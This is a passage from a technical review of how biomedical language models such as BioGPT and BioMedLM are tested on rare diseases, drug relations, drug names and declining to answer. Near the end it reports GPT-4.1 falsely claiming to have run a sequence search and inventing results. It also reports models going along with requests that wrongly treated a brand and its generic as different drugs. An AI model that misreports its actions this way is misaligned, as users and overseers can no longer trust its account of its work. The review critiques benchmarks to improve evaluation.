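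That rise could be a product of the marking. Yi and colleagues test each triple separately, so a disease with four treatments produces the same question four times, each time with a different expected answer. Evans syndrome is a suitable example. In this rare disorder, the immune system destroys the patient's own red blood cells and platelets. *Diagnosis of Evans syndrome* lists four treatments: glucocorticoids (a type of corticosteroid), intravenous immunoglobulin, rituximab and removal of the spleen. *Evans’ Syndrome*, a later review, also names corticosteroids, rituximab and spleen removal as the mainstays. Suppose a model answers "glucocorticoids" every time (the counts are made up):

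| Expected answer | Abstracts | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucocorticoids | 120 | glucocorticoids | correct |
| Rituximab | 8 | glucocorticoids | wrong |
| Spleen removal | 6 | glucocorticoids | wrong |
| Intravenous immunoglobulin | 3 | glucocorticoids | wrong |

The model gave a correct treatment all four times but scored 25%. The one answer marked correct was in the group with 100 to 999 abstracts, and the three marked wrong were in the long tail, so accuracy appears to drop from 100% to 0% as facts get rarer. This pattern should be common, because a model tends to name the treatment that authors mention most. One-to-one facts can't lose marks this way, and frequency had almost no effect on accuracy for them.

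In general, if a model gives an acceptable answer to a share *q* of questions that each have *k* correct answers, its expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{q}{k}$$

If each question has two correct answers, even a perfect model would score only 50%. BioGPT's accuracy could therefore be twice as high on one-to-one facts as on one-to-many facts, even if it had learned both equally well.

The marking is unlikely to explain everything, however. Under this rule, BioMedLM's 37% on one-to-many facts would mean that it answered at least 73% of those questions acceptably, compared with 52% for one-to-one facts. That is hard to believe of a model that scored 50% on a four-option exam. The marking program may have been more lenient than the exact match in Yi and colleagues' formula, for example by giving credit for part of a name. If so, the penalty for a different correct answer would also be smaller.

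Yi and colleagues acknowledge that when a question has several correct answers, the model's output is less likely to match the expected one, but they treat this as a difficulty for the model, not a fault in the marking. Their data and code are public, so someone could settle the matter by asking each question once, marking the response against all the accepted answers and grouping the questions by the count of the most-mentioned answer. Until then, CliKT is better evidence that BioMedLM gives the expected answer less often for rare facts than that it knows nothing about them.

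The 25% in the example is the share of treatments the model named. This is useful to measure because a model that can name only glucocorticoids doesn't help a doctor whose patient hasn't responded to them and who needs to know the other three treatments. Asking for a list, as in the influenza example, would measure this share more directly.

Even the list of four treatments above is incomplete, and a grader using it would count mycophenolate mofetil as an error. In *Predictive factors for severity and poor treatment response in children*, a study of 50 children with Evans syndrome, all received corticosteroids and 30 also received immunoglobulin. The most common second-line drug was mycophenolate, which 17 children received. Only one received rituximab.

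Facts with only one correct answer avoid this problem. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked models for the codes that medical databases assign to terms. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary used mainly for the signs and symptoms of rare diseases, "tremor" is HP:0001337. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of these terms, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did so for 0.4%. On codes from the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do and where, GPT-4o scored 35.6% and Llama 3.1 scored 2.4%.

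Both sets of codes are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from the term. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the low scores on the first set to how rarely those codes appear in the literature, although the terms themselves are common there. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that both halves of a fact must appear together for a model to learn it. Codes are a poor stand-in for treatments, though, because a treatment is usually connected to the disease in some way that a model could learn from other texts. GPT-4o scored 95.3% on gene symbols, which often resemble the name of the protein.

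### Extracting facts about rare diseases

If a model can't recall a rare fact, a user can give it a document that contains the fact. *Comparison of pipeline, sequence-to-sequence, and GPT models for end-to-end relation extraction* (Gupta, Ai and Kavuluru, 2023) tested how well a fine-tuned BioMedLM extracts facts from such documents. The test used RareDis, a collection of articles from the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a US patient organisation. Annotators had marked the diseases, signs and symptoms in each article and the relations between them. In one example, Asherman's syndrome, a scarring of the womb, produces abdominal pain.

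| System | Precision | Share found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline based on PubMedBERT | 56.0% | 48.9% | 52.2 |
| Seq2Rel | 51.5% | 43.5% | 47.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 48.6% | 45.5% | 47.0 |
| BioMedLM | 42.1% | 36.1% | 38.9 |

The pipeline first finds the names in the text and then classifies how each pair is related. It has about 330 million parameters, an eighth as many as BioMedLM. The BioGPT models did even worse than BioMedLM, scoring 10 to 15% lower in F1, and Gupta and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

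The pipeline selects phrases from the document, while BioMedLM can write phrases that the document doesn't contain. Between 3% and 7% of the entities it wrote did not exactly match the annotated ones. Where the article had "muscle twitching", BioMedLM wrote "muscle weakness", which is a different sign and can point to a different diagnosis. It also turned "progressive weakness of the muscles of the legs" into "paralysis of the legs", which overstates the patient's condition. Other changes were harmless, such as "difficulty in speaking" for "ability to speak impaired".

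Gupta and colleagues added an instruction not to generate anything that wasn't in the text. With the output format that had worked best, BioMedLM's F1 fell from 38.9 to 34.1. A more dependable safeguard would be a program that searches the document for each generated phrase and flags those it can't find. It would also flag harmless paraphrases, but a person could review them quickly.

A relation counted as correct only if both names, their types and the relation all matched the annotation. An extra or missing word in a name counted as two errors, a false relation and a missed one. Seq2Rel, for example, lost marks for "range of motion restricted" because the annotators had included the words "may become". All four systems lost marks this way, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the rule is hardest on models that write answers in their own words. BioMedLM's F1 therefore understates how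 much of its output a reader would accept.

BioMedLM's results for individual relations are still poor. It found 33% of the links between a disease and its signs or symptoms, which make up most of the test, while the pipeline found 45%. It found none of the 16 synonym relations and none of the 22 in which one disease raises the risk of another. The small number of training examples (66 and 161) probably explains this more than BioMedLM itself does, since Flan-T5-Large also found none and the pipeline found only three synonyms and one risk relation. Missing synonyms is a practical problem for rare diseases because a search under one name can miss papers that use another.

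The rarity of the diseases is unlikely to explain BioMedLM's low score, because the model also did poorly at extracting relations between chemicals and proteins. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on those relations, the pipeline reached an F1 of 69 and BioMedLM reached 37.

### Rare diseases in exam questions

*Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDis-QA, a test of 1,360 multiple-choice questions on 205 rare diseases. The paper reports baseline scores without retrieval for five small general models, but not for BioGPT or BioMedLM. The last column corrects for guessing as before, assuming four options per question.

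| Model | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.4% | 15% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 46.6% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.3% | 30% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 61.9% | 49% |
| Phi-3 7B | 71.6% | 62% |

The average is 52.8%. The models did better on symptoms, causes and effects than on diagnosis and related disorders.

These scores are weak evidence about seldom-written facts. Wang and colleagues took the questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU, and examiners tend to choose rare diseases that every medical student has to know. One question describes an unvaccinated one-year-old with meningitis and asks which bacterium caused it. The answer, *Haemophilus influenzae*, is in standard textbooks. One disease accounts for more than 100 questions. The test also has no matching set of questions on common diseases, so it can't show how much rarity lowers a model's score.

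Anyone adding BioMedLM to the comparison should use a version that wasn't fine-tuned on MedQA or MedMCQA, because a fine-tuned version may have trained on some of the questions.

### Rare diseases and newer models

Newer general models do well on many questions about a named rare disease. *An Underexplored Frontier* (2026), a review of studies on patient education, reports accuracy of roughly 70% to 100% for ChatGPT, with similar results for other chatbots. In a typical study, researchers asked a chatbot a prepared list of questions about one disease and had clinicians rate the answers. These lists tend to contain questions that patients commonly ask and websites commonly answer.

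Models do much worse when they have to name the disease themselves. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), eight small open models put the right disease first in about 40% of cases for the less rare diseases, but in no more than 5% for the rarest. The best of five medical models reached 7.6% on the rarest. These figures count every case equally, so diseases with many cases dominate them. When each disease counts equally, accuracy is still two to six times lower on the rarest diseases than on the less rare ones.

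Larger models narrow the gap but do not close it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 18.6% on the rarest diseases and 22.4% when it reasoned before answering. The two versions did not answer exactly the same cases, and on the 849 that both answered, reasoning raised the score by only 1.9 points. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer rare general questions competitively. That figure extrapolates far beyond any model they tested, but these results also suggest that increasing model size helps but is expensive.

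Changing how a model gathers information can also help. *MeDxAgent* (2026) uses several AI agents to question a simulated patient and summarise the answers before making a diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 56.3% to 61.1% on common diseases and from 37.1% to 49.0% on rare ones, narrowing the gap from 19 percentage points to 12. The paper suggests that summaries help most when the relevant findings are few and scattered, as they often are in rare diseases. If so, part of the original gap came from losing track of evidence rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

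Real hospital records are a harder test than tidier case reports. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) matched the diseases named in 145 patients' notes to Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases. It used the notes instead of the usual billing codes because many rare diseases have no code that corresponds directly to an Orphanet entry. The models it tested, which it describes as state of the art, did poorly at listing possible diagnoses.

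The rare-disease evaluations show that accuracy on rare diseases has risen but remains clearly lower than on common ones. They don't show the gap narrowing steadily over the years, because each used different cases and none included BioMedLM. Of the tests here, only CliKT has results for both BioMedLM and a later general model. GPT-4o-mini beat BioMedLM by 10 points on long-tail facts and by 19 points on the most-written ones, so the gap between the two kinds of fact was wider for the better model. The newest evaluation dates from August 2026, so none covers the general models released that autumn.

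Most of the tests also don't measure how often a model suggests a rare disease when the patient doesn't have one. According to *RareLens* (2026), existing tests mainly check whether a model can diagnose a rare disease from complete information about the patient. A model that suggests rare diseases too readily could do well on a test made up only of rare cases, then send patients with common illnesses for needless investigations. *RareLens* therefore combines 42,836 rare-disease cases with 114,689 others, so it can measure false alarms as well as missed diagnoses.

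## Testing drug relations

A model can correctly link a drug to a disease but get the relation between them dangerously wrong, for example by writing that the drug treats a condition it causes. An assessor therefore has to test each kind of relation separately and score the relation as well as the names.

| Relation | True statement | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treats disease | Metformin treats type 2 diabetes | Metformin causes type 2 diabetes | A patient stops a drug they need |
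| Drug causes disease | Haloperidol, an antipsychotic, can cause parkinsonism (tremor and stiffness) | Haloperidol treats parkinsonism | A doctor makes the symptoms worse |
| Drug acts on target | Naloxone blocks the mu-opioid receptor | Naloxone activates the mu-opioid receptor | An antidote for overdoses looks like another opioid |
| Drug interacts with drug | Rifampicin, an antibiotic, lowers the level of warfarin, a blood thinner | Rifampicin raises the level of warfarin | A doctor cuts the warfarin dose of a patient who needs more |
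| Brand name equals generic name | Tylenol is acetaminophen (paracetamol) | Tylenol and acetaminophen are different drugs | A patient takes both and doubles the dose |

The direction of a relation also matters. If a model reversed the fourth statement and wrote that warfarin lowers the level of rifampicin, the doctor would monitor the wrong drug.

Two relations can also hold between the same drug and condition. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms and can cause them, so a model that gives only one relation is correct but leaves out information a doctor needs. Contraindication is another relation, and it is easy to confuse with causation. In an example from Rayeed and colleagues, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin is unsafe for people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The drug can make the weakness worse, but it doesn't cause the disease.

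### BioGPT's extraction scores

Luo and colleagues tested how well BioGPT extracts three of these relations from documents. The BC5CDR dataset covers chemicals that cause diseases, KD-DTI covers drugs and their targets, and DDI covers interactions between drugs.

BioGPT writes each triple as a sentence of the form "the relation between X and Y is Z". It separates the sentences with semicolons, and a program matches the pattern to turn them back into triples. BC5CDR has only one relation, so for that dataset the model writes that the relation between the chemical and the disease "exists". That wording leaves out the most important point, that the chemical does harm, so a reader who doesn't know how BC5CDR defines the relation could mistake a list of side effects for a list of treatments.

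Luo and colleagues chose this format after testing four on KD-DTI. It had an F1 score of 38.38, compared with 37.77 for "X is the inhibitor of Y", 37.32 for a format with special markers instead of a sentence, and 36.57 for "X inhibits Y". They concluded that natural sentences work better than markers, although the simplest sentence, "X inhibits Y", scored lower than the markers.

| Test | Precision | Share found | F1 | Best other system's F1 | BioGPT-Large's F1 |
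|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (chemical causes disease) | 49.44% | 41.28% | 44.98 | 40.2 | 50.12 |
| KD-DTI (drug acts on target) | 40.00% | 39.72% | 38.42 | 33.32 | 38.39 |
| DDI (drug interacts with drug) | 41.70% | 44.75% | 40.76 | 40.56 | 44.89 |

These were the best scores in the paper's 2022 comparison of end-to-end systems, which receive only the text and have to find the names themselves. On drug interactions, BioGPT led by just 0.2 points over REBEL, a general extraction system with extra training on triples from Wikipedia. BioGPT-Large scored higher than BioGPT on two tests but not on drug targets.

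The BC5CDR result is easier to judge in counts. Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 true relations. BioGPT finds 41.28% of them, or about 413, and misses 587. Those 413 make up 49.44% of its output, so

$$\text{false relations} = \frac{413}{0.4944} - 413 \approx 422$$

A team collecting side effects this way would get a list of 835 entries, 422 of them false, and would miss 587 true ones, more than half of the total. Some of the false entries may be nearly correct. If the marking required exact names, as in the RareDis test, a true relation with one wrong word in a name would count as both a false entry and a missed one.

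This calculation would be unreliable for the other two tests, KD-DTI and DDI, because their figures are inconsistent. An F1 score must lie between precision and share found, but on both tests it is lower than either. This could happen if Luo and colleagues scored each document separately and averaged the results. Suppose one document has a precision of 100% and a share found of 20%, and another has the reverse. Both averages are 60%, but each document's F1 is only 33. However, the paper describes its scores as micro-F1, which pools all documents before calculating, and it doesn't explain the mismatch.

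A doctor may not know what to do from a DDI triple, even a correct one. The annotators labelled each interaction by the kind of information in the text, such as a mechanism, an effect or a piece of advice. A triple that links rifampicin and warfarin with the label "mechanism" doesn't show which drug changes the level of the other, or whether the level rises or falls, so the reader has to go back to the document to find out.

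### Treatments that the literature seems to confirm

When a model recalls a drug relation, there is no source document to check it against, so the assessor has to find the evidence. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) automated this search for ChatGPT, a general-purpose model, in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*. They had ChatGPT generate 2,625 disease-drug pairs and checked them in two stages.

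The researchers first looked up the names in ontologies, structured vocabularies that list a term's synonyms. They found 98% of the diseases in the Human Disease Ontology and 91% of the drugs in ChEBI, a catalogue of chemicals. Most of the names ChatGPT wrote were therefore those of real diseases and drugs, but the lookup did not test whether the drugs treat the diseases. The identification codes ChatGPT gave with the names were often invalid.

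Hamed and colleagues then searched PubMed abstracts for each pair and counted it as verified if at least one abstract contained both names. By this measure, they verified 86% of the pairs using abstracts from 2009 to 2014 and 90% using those from 2020 to 2024. They state that they didn't examine what the abstracts reported about the two terms.

An abstract can name a drug and a disease together even when the drug doesn't treat the disease. The drug may have caused the disease or failed against it in a trial, or patients may have had the disease while taking the drug for something else. Hydroxychloroquine and COVID-19 appear together in many abstracts, including those of trials that found no benefit, so BioGPT's output that the drug can treat COVID-19 would pass the check.

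Hamed and colleagues print sample pairs that link breast cancer to carbamazepine (an epilepsy drug), asthma to zidovudine (an HIV drug) and high cholesterol to fluoxetine (an antidepressant). None of these drugs is a standard treatment for the disease it is paired with. An abstract about asthma in people with HIV could easily name zidovudine and so "verify" the asthma pair. The wording of the prompt may partly explain why ChatGPT produced these pairs. The only prompt the paper prints, which is for symptoms, asks just for "associations", and if the drug prompt used the same word, it didn't clearly ask for treatments.

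The researchers also describe the link between lapatinib and non-small cell lung cancer as proven correct. US regulators approved lapatinib for breast cancer, not lung cancer. Researchers have studied it in lung cancer, so an abstract could mention both.

Rayeed and colleagues tested how often PubMed abstracts that mention a drug and a disease together also state that the drug treats the disease. They used only pairs in which it does. A language model classified the matching sentences, which stated the treatment for only 70% of the pairs that abstracts mentioned together. Four human annotators checked a sample of 160 sentences from all the sources in the study, and the model's classifications matched their majority verdict on 95.5%. So even when a treatment is genuine, an abstract that mentions both the drug and the disease is often not evidence for it. The share of pairs with a sentence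 stating the treatment is likely to be lower when a model has made up the pairs.

A check like the one in Hamed and colleagues' study also needs a control, such as the same drugs shuffled among the diseases. If 60% of the shuffled pairs also appeared in PubMed, a rate of 90% for the original pairs would be much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A better reference is a database that records the relation itself, such as DrugCentral, which lists indications and contraindications separately.

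### Contraindications, interactions and doses

Models that identify many treatments correctly still do poorly on contraindications. As described earlier, the Qwen2.5 models scored near chance on contraindications, but this could have been specific to that family of models, or the wrong options could have been easy to rule out only in the treatment questions. Rayeed and colleagues repeated the test with closely related diseases as the wrong options and let the models decline to answer. OLMo-2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, got 56% of the treatments and 33% of the contraindications right. Granite-3.1, a general model from IBM, got 59% of the treatments right but only 13% of the contraindications, partly because it declined to answer two thirds of the contraindication questions.

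Missing text doesn't fully explain the gap. In the original test, the largest Qwen model got 84% of treatments right when the drug's Wikipedia article named the disease, but only 40% of contraindications that the article named. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses at the start and bury its warnings in long lists.

A doctor also has to notice when a contraindication or interaction applies to the patient. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this in 2,443 simulated consultations. Each consultation mentions a condition or another medicine that makes a particular drug unsafe. The model then chooses among three drugs: one unrelated to the complaint, one that treats it but is unsafe for this patient, and one that treats it safely.

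| Model | Contraindications | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 42.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 43.2% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 22.3% |
| Average of all eight models | 44.2% | 28.2% |

All eight are general models, and newer ones have since replaced them. Every one did worse on interactions than on contraindications. Seven of the eight scored below the 33% expected from random choice on interactions. A model that ruled out the unrelated drug and picked at random between the other two would score 50%. The scores are most likely so low because the models often chose the unsafe drug, since it suits the complaint, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the models chose each wrong option.

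Errors in the answer key could also lower the scores. Zhao and colleagues counted a drug as safe if it treats the complaint and their database didn't list the relevant risk. A gap in the database would therefore make an unsafe drug the "correct" answer. GPT-4 screened the cases for quality, and the paper doesn't describe a review by clinicians. *RxSafeBench* is good evidence that interactions are harder for these models than contraindications, but weak evidence of how often the models would harm a patient.

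Real medication lists make a more convincing test. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) compared the model's results for intensive-care patients with those of the interaction checker in UpToDate, a clinical reference work. An assessor could test BioGPT or BioMedLM in the same way. A pharmacist should review disagreements between the model and the checker, because interaction checkers apply fixed rules and take little account of the individual patient.

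Neither *RxSafeBench* nor Rayeed and colleagues' study tests doses, which don't fit into a simple triple such as "methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis." A model may recall that triple and still get the dose wrong. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same amount every day can kill them. The correct dose also depends on the patient's kidney function and on the disease, since doctors give much larger amounts for some cancers.

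An assessor can test doses by stating the drug, disease, route, age and kidney function in each question, and marking the amount, unit and interval separately. A single mark would not distinguish a slightly low dose from a tenfold overdose. BioMedLM's doses deserve particular suspicion because the model makes errors with numbers.

### Guessing from a drug's name

Many generic drug names indicate the drug's class. For example, names ending in "-cillin" belong to penicillin antibiotics, and names ending in "-olol" usually belong to beta blockers. A model can therefore classify a drug correctly from its name alone. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with invented drug names. "Dimicillin" has a meaningless beginning and a real ending, while both parts of "dimiglimto" are meaningless.

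They compared the probability that a model gave to the correct description of a real drug with the probability it gave to the same description for the invented names:

$$\text{ending score} = \frac{p_{\text{real ending only}} - p_{\text{nonsense}}}{p_{\text{real name}} - p_{\text{nonsense}}}$$

In a made-up example, a model gives the description of a penicillin antibiotic a probability of 90% for ampicillin, 70% for the invented name dimicillin and 10% for the invented name dimiglimto. The score for the ending is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three quarters of what looked like knowledge of ampicillin. Mo and colleagues averaged the score over ten invented variants of each name. They calculated similar scores for the stem and for the combination of stem and ending. The combination score reflects knowledge of the particular drug.

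The study includes Meditron3, a medical model fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Of 653 real drugs in a multiple-choice test, Meditron3 relied mainly on the name's ending for 204 and on the whole name for 152. For another 242, its answers didn't differ reliably from those for nonsense names. Qwen2.5's figures were almost the same, at 206, 157 and 250. By this measure, medical fine-tuning had added hardly any knowledge of individual drugs. The list contains many obscure drugs, so the proportions would probably be better for commonly prescribed ones.

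Guessing from the ending of a drug's name often gives the right class, but the details can be wrong. OLMo-3, a general-purpose model, confused antazoline with naphazoline and described antazoline as having naphazoline's mechanism. Antazoline is an antihistamine, while naphazoline narrows blood vessels. OLMo-3 also attributed the targets and trial results of other "-ciclib" drugs to seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug. BioGPT's description of apricitabine as a form of decitabine may be the same kind of error.

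Mo and colleagues also examined 70 answers in which models treated invented drugs as real. In 79% of these answers, at least some of the claims were true of a real drug. A reader who looked up such a claim might find a genuine paper and take it as confirmation, as in Hamed and colleagues' literature check.

The models' answers rarely showed that they were guesses. When asked to explain its choices for 70 invented drug names with real endings, Meditron3 picked the description matching the ending 42 times but mentioned the ending in only two of those explanations. Since the explanations are unreliable, a better test is to ask about several drugs with the same ending, concentrating on facts that differ between them. If the answers for antazoline and naphazoline are interchangeable, the model is probably relying only on the ending.

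### Brand and generic names

Brand names usually lack these informative endings, so a model must have learned which drug each one refers to. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. The correct answers stayed the same, so a model that linked each brand name to the right drug would have kept its score.

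Swapping drug names can make a question wrong or ambiguous, since some brands contain two drugs and some are creams, which make no sense in a question about an infusion. Two physicians reviewed the altered questions and removed those with such problems. The table shows average accuracy on the two tests. The last three models are versions of Llama 3 that other developers had fine-tuned on biomedical material.

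| Model | Generic names | Brand names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.1 |
| Medical version 1 of Llama 3 8B | 80% | 66% | −14 |
| Medical version 2 of Llama 3 8B | 85% | 70% | −15 |
| Medical version of Llama 3 70B | 75% | 66% | −9 |

General models lost about 4 points on average when brand names replaced generic ones. The medical versions of the 8B model lost more than twice as much as the original. The better of them beat Llama 3 70B, a model almost nine times its size, by 8 points with generic names but only matched it with brand names. This suggests that much of the gain from fine-tuning depended on the wording of exam questions, which mostly use generic names.

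Some of the figures for commercial models look unreliable. In the paper, GPT-3.5 scores 97% with generic names, well above the newer and stronger GPT-4o, and Gemini 1 Pro improves by 4 points when the names change. The drop in open models' scores is more convincing because it appears in every one with at least 7 billion parameters.

Gallifant and colleagues tested whether the models could match brand names to generic names. Larger models did so with more than 97% accuracy in multiple-choice questions, so a failure to recognise the names can't explain their drop in accuracy. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the original questions. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from the test questions and found matches for 99% of MedQA questions and 34% of MedMCQA questions.

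If memorised wording caused the drop, scores should have fallen further on MedQA, which overlaps more, but they fell further on MedMCQA. A simpler possibility is that models learn medical facts mostly under a drug's generic name and can't always apply them when a question uses the brand name. In the Pile, which supplied BioMedLM's PubMed text, the median generic name in the study appears about 28,000 times and the median brand name 19 times.

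Gallifant and colleagues didn't test BioGPT or BioMedLM, but both are likely to have this problem because they learned from journal articles, which generally use generic names. An assessor should ask the model every drug question twice, once with the brand name and once with the generic name, and count the pairs in which the answer changes. This matters most if patients will use the model. Gallifant and colleagues keep the altered questions in their test, *RABBITS*, private to prevent models from training on them, so an assessor would have to make a new set.

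Drug names also vary with the audience. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the names that general models use for three psychiatric drugs. Among replies that named the antidepressant sertraline, 17% of those to clinicians and 35% of those to patients included its brand name, Zoloft. A test written only with generic names would therefore match conversations with clinicians better than conversations with patients.

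A model that can match two names for the same drug may still fail to use that fact when answering a request. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five general models requests that wrongly treated a brand and its generic as different drugs, much like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match the names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4 and two related OpenAI models complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall how the two drugs were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason. A matching test alone would miss this failure, so an assessor should also include questions that contain the error and check whether the model corrects it.

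## Testing whether the model shows that it does not know

A doctor who gets a wrong answer about a drug may act on it without checking further, whereas one who gets no answer will look it up elsewhere. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, noting that a false answer in research can waste a laboratory's time and money. A model that often makes mistakes could therefore still be useful if it declined questions it was likely to get wrong or gave a reliable confidence figure with each answer.

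BioGPT and BioMedLM have no built-in way to decline to answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 100%, so the program has a token to pick whether or not the training text contained the fact.

Chatbot developers can later train a model on examples of declining to answer, but PubMed abstracts contain hardly any. When authors write that something is unknown, they mean that researchers haven't established it. A model can copy this wording and call something unknown when it is known, as BioGPT did in its text on xylazine.

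### GeneTuring

Shang and colleagues counted how often language models gave wrong answers and how often they said they could not answer. Their test, GeneTuring, has 16 modules of 100 questions each about genes and DNA. Some modules cover a gene's official name, its chromosome or the genes linked to a disease. In others, the model is given a DNA sequence and must, for example, identify the species it comes from. They tested ten set-ups: BioGPT, BioMedLM, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o with and without web access, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemini Advanced and three systems that can query genetic databases.

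The researchers collected three answers per question from each set-up and graded all 48,000 by hand. They recorded whether each answer addressed the question, whether it was correct, whether it was a confident error and whether it stated that the model couldn't answer.

Because BioGPT and BioMedLM are built to continue text, Shang and colleagues reworded every question as an unfinished sentence. For example, the question about where the gene TP53 is located became "TP53 gene is located on human genome chromosome". Both models still often failed to address the question, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced always addressed it. Shang and colleagues attribute these failures to the older models' limited capacity and their reliance on completing sentences.

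Some of the recast sentences may also be part of the problem. For example, "Regarding whether the gene codes for a protein, TP53 is" could naturally continue with "a tumour suppressor", which is true but doesn't answer the question.

BioGPT, BioMedLM and GPT-3.5 had the lowest overall scores. The first version of the test, which Hou and Ji (2023) introduced in *GeneTuring tests GPT models in genomics*, had 12 modules of 50 questions. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, reprint the scores for nine of them, including these five:

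| Module (2023 version) | BioGPT | BioMedLM | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official name for a gene's alias | 0% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| Chromosome of a gene | 4% | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Chromosome of a DNA variant | 5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Genes linked to a disease | 2% | 16% | 34% | 31% |
| Whether a gene codes for a protein | 18% | 37% | 70% | 54% |
| Average of all nine modules | 4% | 8% | 16% | 12% |

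Random guessing would score about 50% on the yes-or-no protein question, so BioGPT's 18% probably means that it seldom answered yes or no, rather than that it had learned the wrong answers. When asked which chromosome a gene is on, BioMedLM scored 12%, hardly better than always answering "chromosome 1", which carries about a tenth of human genes.

GeneTuring's module on gene–disease links is the closest to clinical use. General models have improved on these questions since 2023, but *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* (2026) still reports scores of only 33% for GPT-4o-mini and 56% for GPT-4o without outside sources.

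GeneTuring's overall averages are a poor measure of how well BioGPT recalls medical facts. Six of the 16 modules in the 2025 version involve raw DNA sequences, and two of those require the model to write a computer program, which BioGPT was not designed to do. GeneTuring also averages the scores of BioGPT's three highest-ranked answers, although a user would normally see only the first.

How often the newer models replied that they could not answer depended heavily on the task. They often did so when given a DNA sequence to match to a genome. Gemini Advanced, for instance, replied to one such question that it could not determine the organism from a short sequence alone. The models rarely gave such replies when asked to convert a gene's database code into its name, and GPT-4o without web access got 99% of those conversions wrong.

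A database code looks like something a model might have memorised, while a long DNA sequence calls for a search tool. The models may therefore have learned to decline certain kinds of question rather than to detect which facts they lack. Even declining by kind of question is unreliable. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sometimes claimed to have run a sequence search and made up the results.

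### Scoring an answer that the model withholds

An exam that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a blank scores no better than an error. For GeneTuring's overall score, Shang and colleagues gave −1 to a wholly wrong answer, 0 to an admission of inability and up to 1 to a correct answer. This rule can reverse a ranking, as in this made-up comparison of two models on 100 questions:

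| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | GeneTuring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | (40 − 60)/100 = −0.20 |
| Model B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | (30 − 10)/100 = +0.20 |

Model A answers more questions correctly than Model B (40% against 30%), but 60% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 25% of Model B's. Model B therefore scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.2 points. With a penalty of *c* points, Model A scores 0.40 − 0.60*c* and Model B scores 0.30 − 0.10*c*.

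Under this rule, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat model A, so an assessor should report separately how many answerable questions a model declined. This matters for models such as Granite-3.1, which declined two thirds of the contraindication questions in Rayeed and colleagues' test.

GeneTuring also gives 0 to an answer that doesn't address the question. BioGPT and BioMedLM therefore lost no points for irrelevant answers, but they still ranked near the bottom.

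Partly correct answers avoid the penalty too. For disease genes, the score is the share of the accepted genes that the answer mentions. If a disease has two accepted genes, an answer that lists one of them and nine unrelated genes scores 0.5. A test for clinical use should subtract points for unrelated genes.

### Measuring confidence

A model that never declines to answer may still produce a usable warning that an answer is unreliable. The most direct warning is a low token probability, the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. Anyone who downloads BioGPT or BioMedLM can read these probabilities, whereas some commercial services hide them. They are easier to interpret on multiple-choice questions, where the chosen option has a single probability, than in free text. In free text, the model may split its probability between synonyms such as "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol", so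 each name can have a low probability even when the model has learned the fact.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers avoids part of this problem. An assessor samples, say, ten answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same. If seven name insulin, the agreement is 70%. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computing as sampling one, and high agreement is weak evidence of knowledge when the prompt itself favours the answer, as with BioGPT's *Aspergillus*. Sung and colleagues' control, which removes the subject from the prompt, can detect such cases.

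Chatbots can also state their confidence as a number, but a base model such as BioMedLM would only continue the prompt with a plausible-looking number.

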